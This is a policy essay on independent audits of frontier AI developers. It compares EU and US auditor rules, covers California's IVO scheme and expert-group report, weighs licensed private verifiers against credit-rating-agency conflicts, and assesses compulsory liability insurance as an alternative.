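Evaluators have begun to write standards for themselves. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the launch of a network of independent evaluation organisations, which released AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Such a standard lets evaluators refuse bad terms together, so that a developer can't simply turn to a more obliging evaluator, but it can't make a developer accept the standard's terms.

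Governments have so far mostly let developers choose their own auditors. The table compares three American laws with Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to very large online platforms and search engines and is the oldest of the four.

| Law | Who chooses the auditor | Limits on money and other ties | Access | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform | No fee that depends on the result; no related consulting for a year before or after; ten years at most | Relevant data and premises | The report, minus confidential information |
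| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | No financial interest either way; no payment that depends on the result | Reasonably necessary material | A summary |
| California AB 1405 | Whoever orders the audit | No interest likely to impair judgement; no auditing of one's own work; no job talks during the audit | No right, but the auditor must list the gaps | The auditor's registration, not its report |
| California SB 813 | Whoever orders the audit | Market-rate payment that does not depend on the result; no operational or management dependence | No right | The auditor's methods and relevant changes in its funding |

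All four sets of rules allow the audited company to pay the auditor. The Digital Services Act even requires it to, and treats the fee as harmless if it doesn't depend on the result. None of the four removes the auditor's hope of another contract. The Act's ban on related consulting is the strictest of the four, but its ten-year limit would not affect any AI evaluator until the 2030s.

The EU's Code of Practice, which AI developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has separate terms for the most capable models. Signatories promise to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, but the developers choose the evaluators. A developer may skip outside evaluation if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable in a field with few experts, though a developer that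 offers poor terms may also find nobody. The code expects evaluators to get "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

The Illinois law also has gaps. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30 days, so the audited company writes the only version the public is sure to see. HireVue's handling of its audit shows how this can go wrong. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which hardly exist for AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* notes that the statute doesn't settle who will do the audits. Accounting and consulting firms did most of the first audits under the Digital Services Act and may well do these too.

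California's laws regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) creates a voluntary status, the independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors that a state agency judges expert at assessing AI risks. The agency must consider conflicts of interest when deciding whether to designate or suspend an IVO. It must also convene standards working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so people whose employers face audits will help write the criteria. If somebody sues a developer, an audit that meets the standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

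#### The California expert group

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to carry them out sooner. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the criteria for IVOs are now due by May 2027, eight months early. The order also convened the expert group, whose topics include a requirement that developers embed an IVO on site, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

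The group's report came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises it as calling for state safety standards and for independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. Neither this summary nor CalMatters' list of the recommendations mentions on-site embedding. Testing during training would be difficult without some presence inside the company, but that presence could consist of regular visits or remote access.

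The group also recommended that the state license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. These are still proposals, which legislators can take up from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick action on incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers, but he did not mention auditors in his quoted statement.

Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied in the same report that organisations do the minimum when they only want to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. But such organisations might not have their systems audited at all if audits weren't compulsory.

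### The dispute over licensed competition

SB 813 takes its central idea from a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They proposed that governments license private regulators and require developers to buy their services. The government would decide which outcomes count as safe, and the private regulators would compete to find the best ways of achieving them. Fathom promotes a voluntary version in which developers that pass get some protection from lawsuits.

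According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters of private verification argue that legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that rules fixed in advance can't keep up with the technology. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and that competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, adds that separating technical verification from political decisions would "insulate the facts" from politics. White House officials stopped CAISI from publishing in 2026, which gives that argument some force.

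In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl objects that developers would be the IVOs' customers, so an IVO that asks for more than the government's minimum would lose business to a faster, cheaper one. He compares IVOs to credit rating agencies, which the government also recognized. An agency that refused to give a bank's mortgage securities the top rating immediately lost the work to a competitor, while the penalties for bad ratings took about a decade to arrive and never threatened the agencies' survival.

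Scholl also doubts that customers would correct the problem. The buyer of a building wants strict fire codes because she could lose the building, but the buyer of an AI service might prefer a lightly checked model with more features, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. He is also sceptical of Freedman's separation, because good evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics.

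Supporters can reply that the state can revoke an IVO's licence if the companies it certifies fail to meet the required outcomes. Rating agencies faced no serious threat of this kind before 2008. But the threat works only if the regulator is willing to carry it out. Connecticut's pilot scheme allows at most five IVOs. If one of them certified 30 per cent of the market, revoking its licence would leave many developers uncertified and give the remaining IVOs more power. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of concentrating the market further. Some outcomes also come too late to be a useful test, because the state cannot reasonably wait for a catastrophe to find out that an IVO was careless.

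Hadfield and Clark's version lets private regulators impose penalties short of withdrawing certification. Scholl writes that Fathom's version omits this power, and that an IVO could therefore discipline a developer only by withdrawing certification and giving up its own income.

Random assignment would answer the objection about customers, but Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. That is true if auditors compete only for developers, but they could compete for the regulator's approval instead. For example, a regulator could divide 100 audits a year equally among five auditors, then move 5 audits from the least accurate to the most accurate, as measured by back-checks. Developers couldn't reward leniency, because they wouldn't choose their auditors, and an auditor with a better method would get more work. This would work for safeguards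 that a second team can attack again. For judgements about a company's honesty, the regulator would have little to measure and might reward auditors who agreed with it.

Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised California to consider assigning auditors, which suggests that a supporter of regulatory markets can accept limits on developers' choice of auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers retain licensed IVOs, though according to AI Frontiers, developers would typically select and pay their IVOs under the existing proposals.

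### Putting insurers' capital at risk

The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law & AI also published, proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. The insurer would send in its own inspectors and use their findings to set its price or refuse cover. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay for the harm, whereas an auditor may keep its fee after passing a dangerous model. The insurer also has a reason not to overestimate the danger, because the developer can go to another insurer if the price is inflated.

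Insurance has produced good inspectors before. Koivula and Tlaie write that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices. But there were many boilers, they were similar, and they exploded often enough for people to learn what a dangerous one looked like.

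Catastrophes from AI would be rare and unlike one another, so insurers would have little to learn from. The chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe is about 90 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 in 100, and about 99 per cent if it is 1 in 1,000. An insurer would therefore learn almost nothing from ten quiet years about which risk it had been covering, even though the right premium differs tenfold between the two.

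An insurer also can't lose more than it has promised to pay. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $50 billion of harm, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $1 million. An inspection that cost $10 million a year and halved the risk would save the public $25 million a year and the insurer $500,000. The insurer would not pay for it, even if it knew the risk exactly. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI risks are difficult to insure because they are systemic and global, and they want stronger liability laws alongside insurance.

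People who risk their own capital can still badly misjudge rare disasters. Before 2008, a unit of the insurance company AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities of the kind that rating agencies had overrated. The contracts were not legally insurance, but they put AIG's own money at stake, and the company needed a government rescue. A company that expects such a rescue has less reason to be careful.

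Insurers may refuse to cover what they can't price. After the September 2001 attacks, many American insurers excluded terrorism from their policies, and Congress agreed in 2002 to share the losses. Supporters of compulsory insurance can point to nuclear power, where a layered arrangement has worked for decades under American law. Each reactor's private insurance pays first, all the reactor owners share the next layer, and the law caps the total. Sharing the second layer gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. AI developers could share losses in the same way, though the public would still bear any losses above the cap.

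They also reply that insurers can be useful without predicting the worst case. Break-ins like the one at Hugging Face are small enough to insure and may soon be common enough to price. An insurer that covered them would press developers to confine their agents better, which should also reduce the risk of something worse. This works for dangers that first show up as smaller accidents, but it would do much less about a model that helps someone build a biological weapon on the first attempt.

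Insurance would not make inspectors' findings public. An insurer's inspectors report to the insurer, which has commercial reasons to keep their findings from its competitors. The public would learn that a developer was insured, and perhaps at what price, but not which faults the inspectors had found. A published audit would still be necessary, and the insurer might read it more critically than most.

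The table sets the remedies against the main ties between an auditor and those with a stake in the result.

| Remedy | Fees | Ownership and jobs | State pressure | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals, if the auditor is free to speak | Reveals redactions |
| Bans on other services, and fee limits | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Bans on shares, and cooling-off periods | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves |
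| Rotation | Shortens | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves, and wastes time spent learning |
| Selection by a regulator | Removes the need to please the developer for repeat work | Leaves | May increase | Leaves |
| Central fund | Cuts, if contributions are compulsory | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Back-checks and an overseer | Makes leniency riskier | Makes leniency riskier | Leaves, if the state controls the overseer | Leaves, and needs access too |
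| Several auditors with different backers | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves |
| Legal rights to see files and publish | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces, if they also bind officials | Cuts |
| Compulsory insurance | Makes leniency costly to the insurer | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
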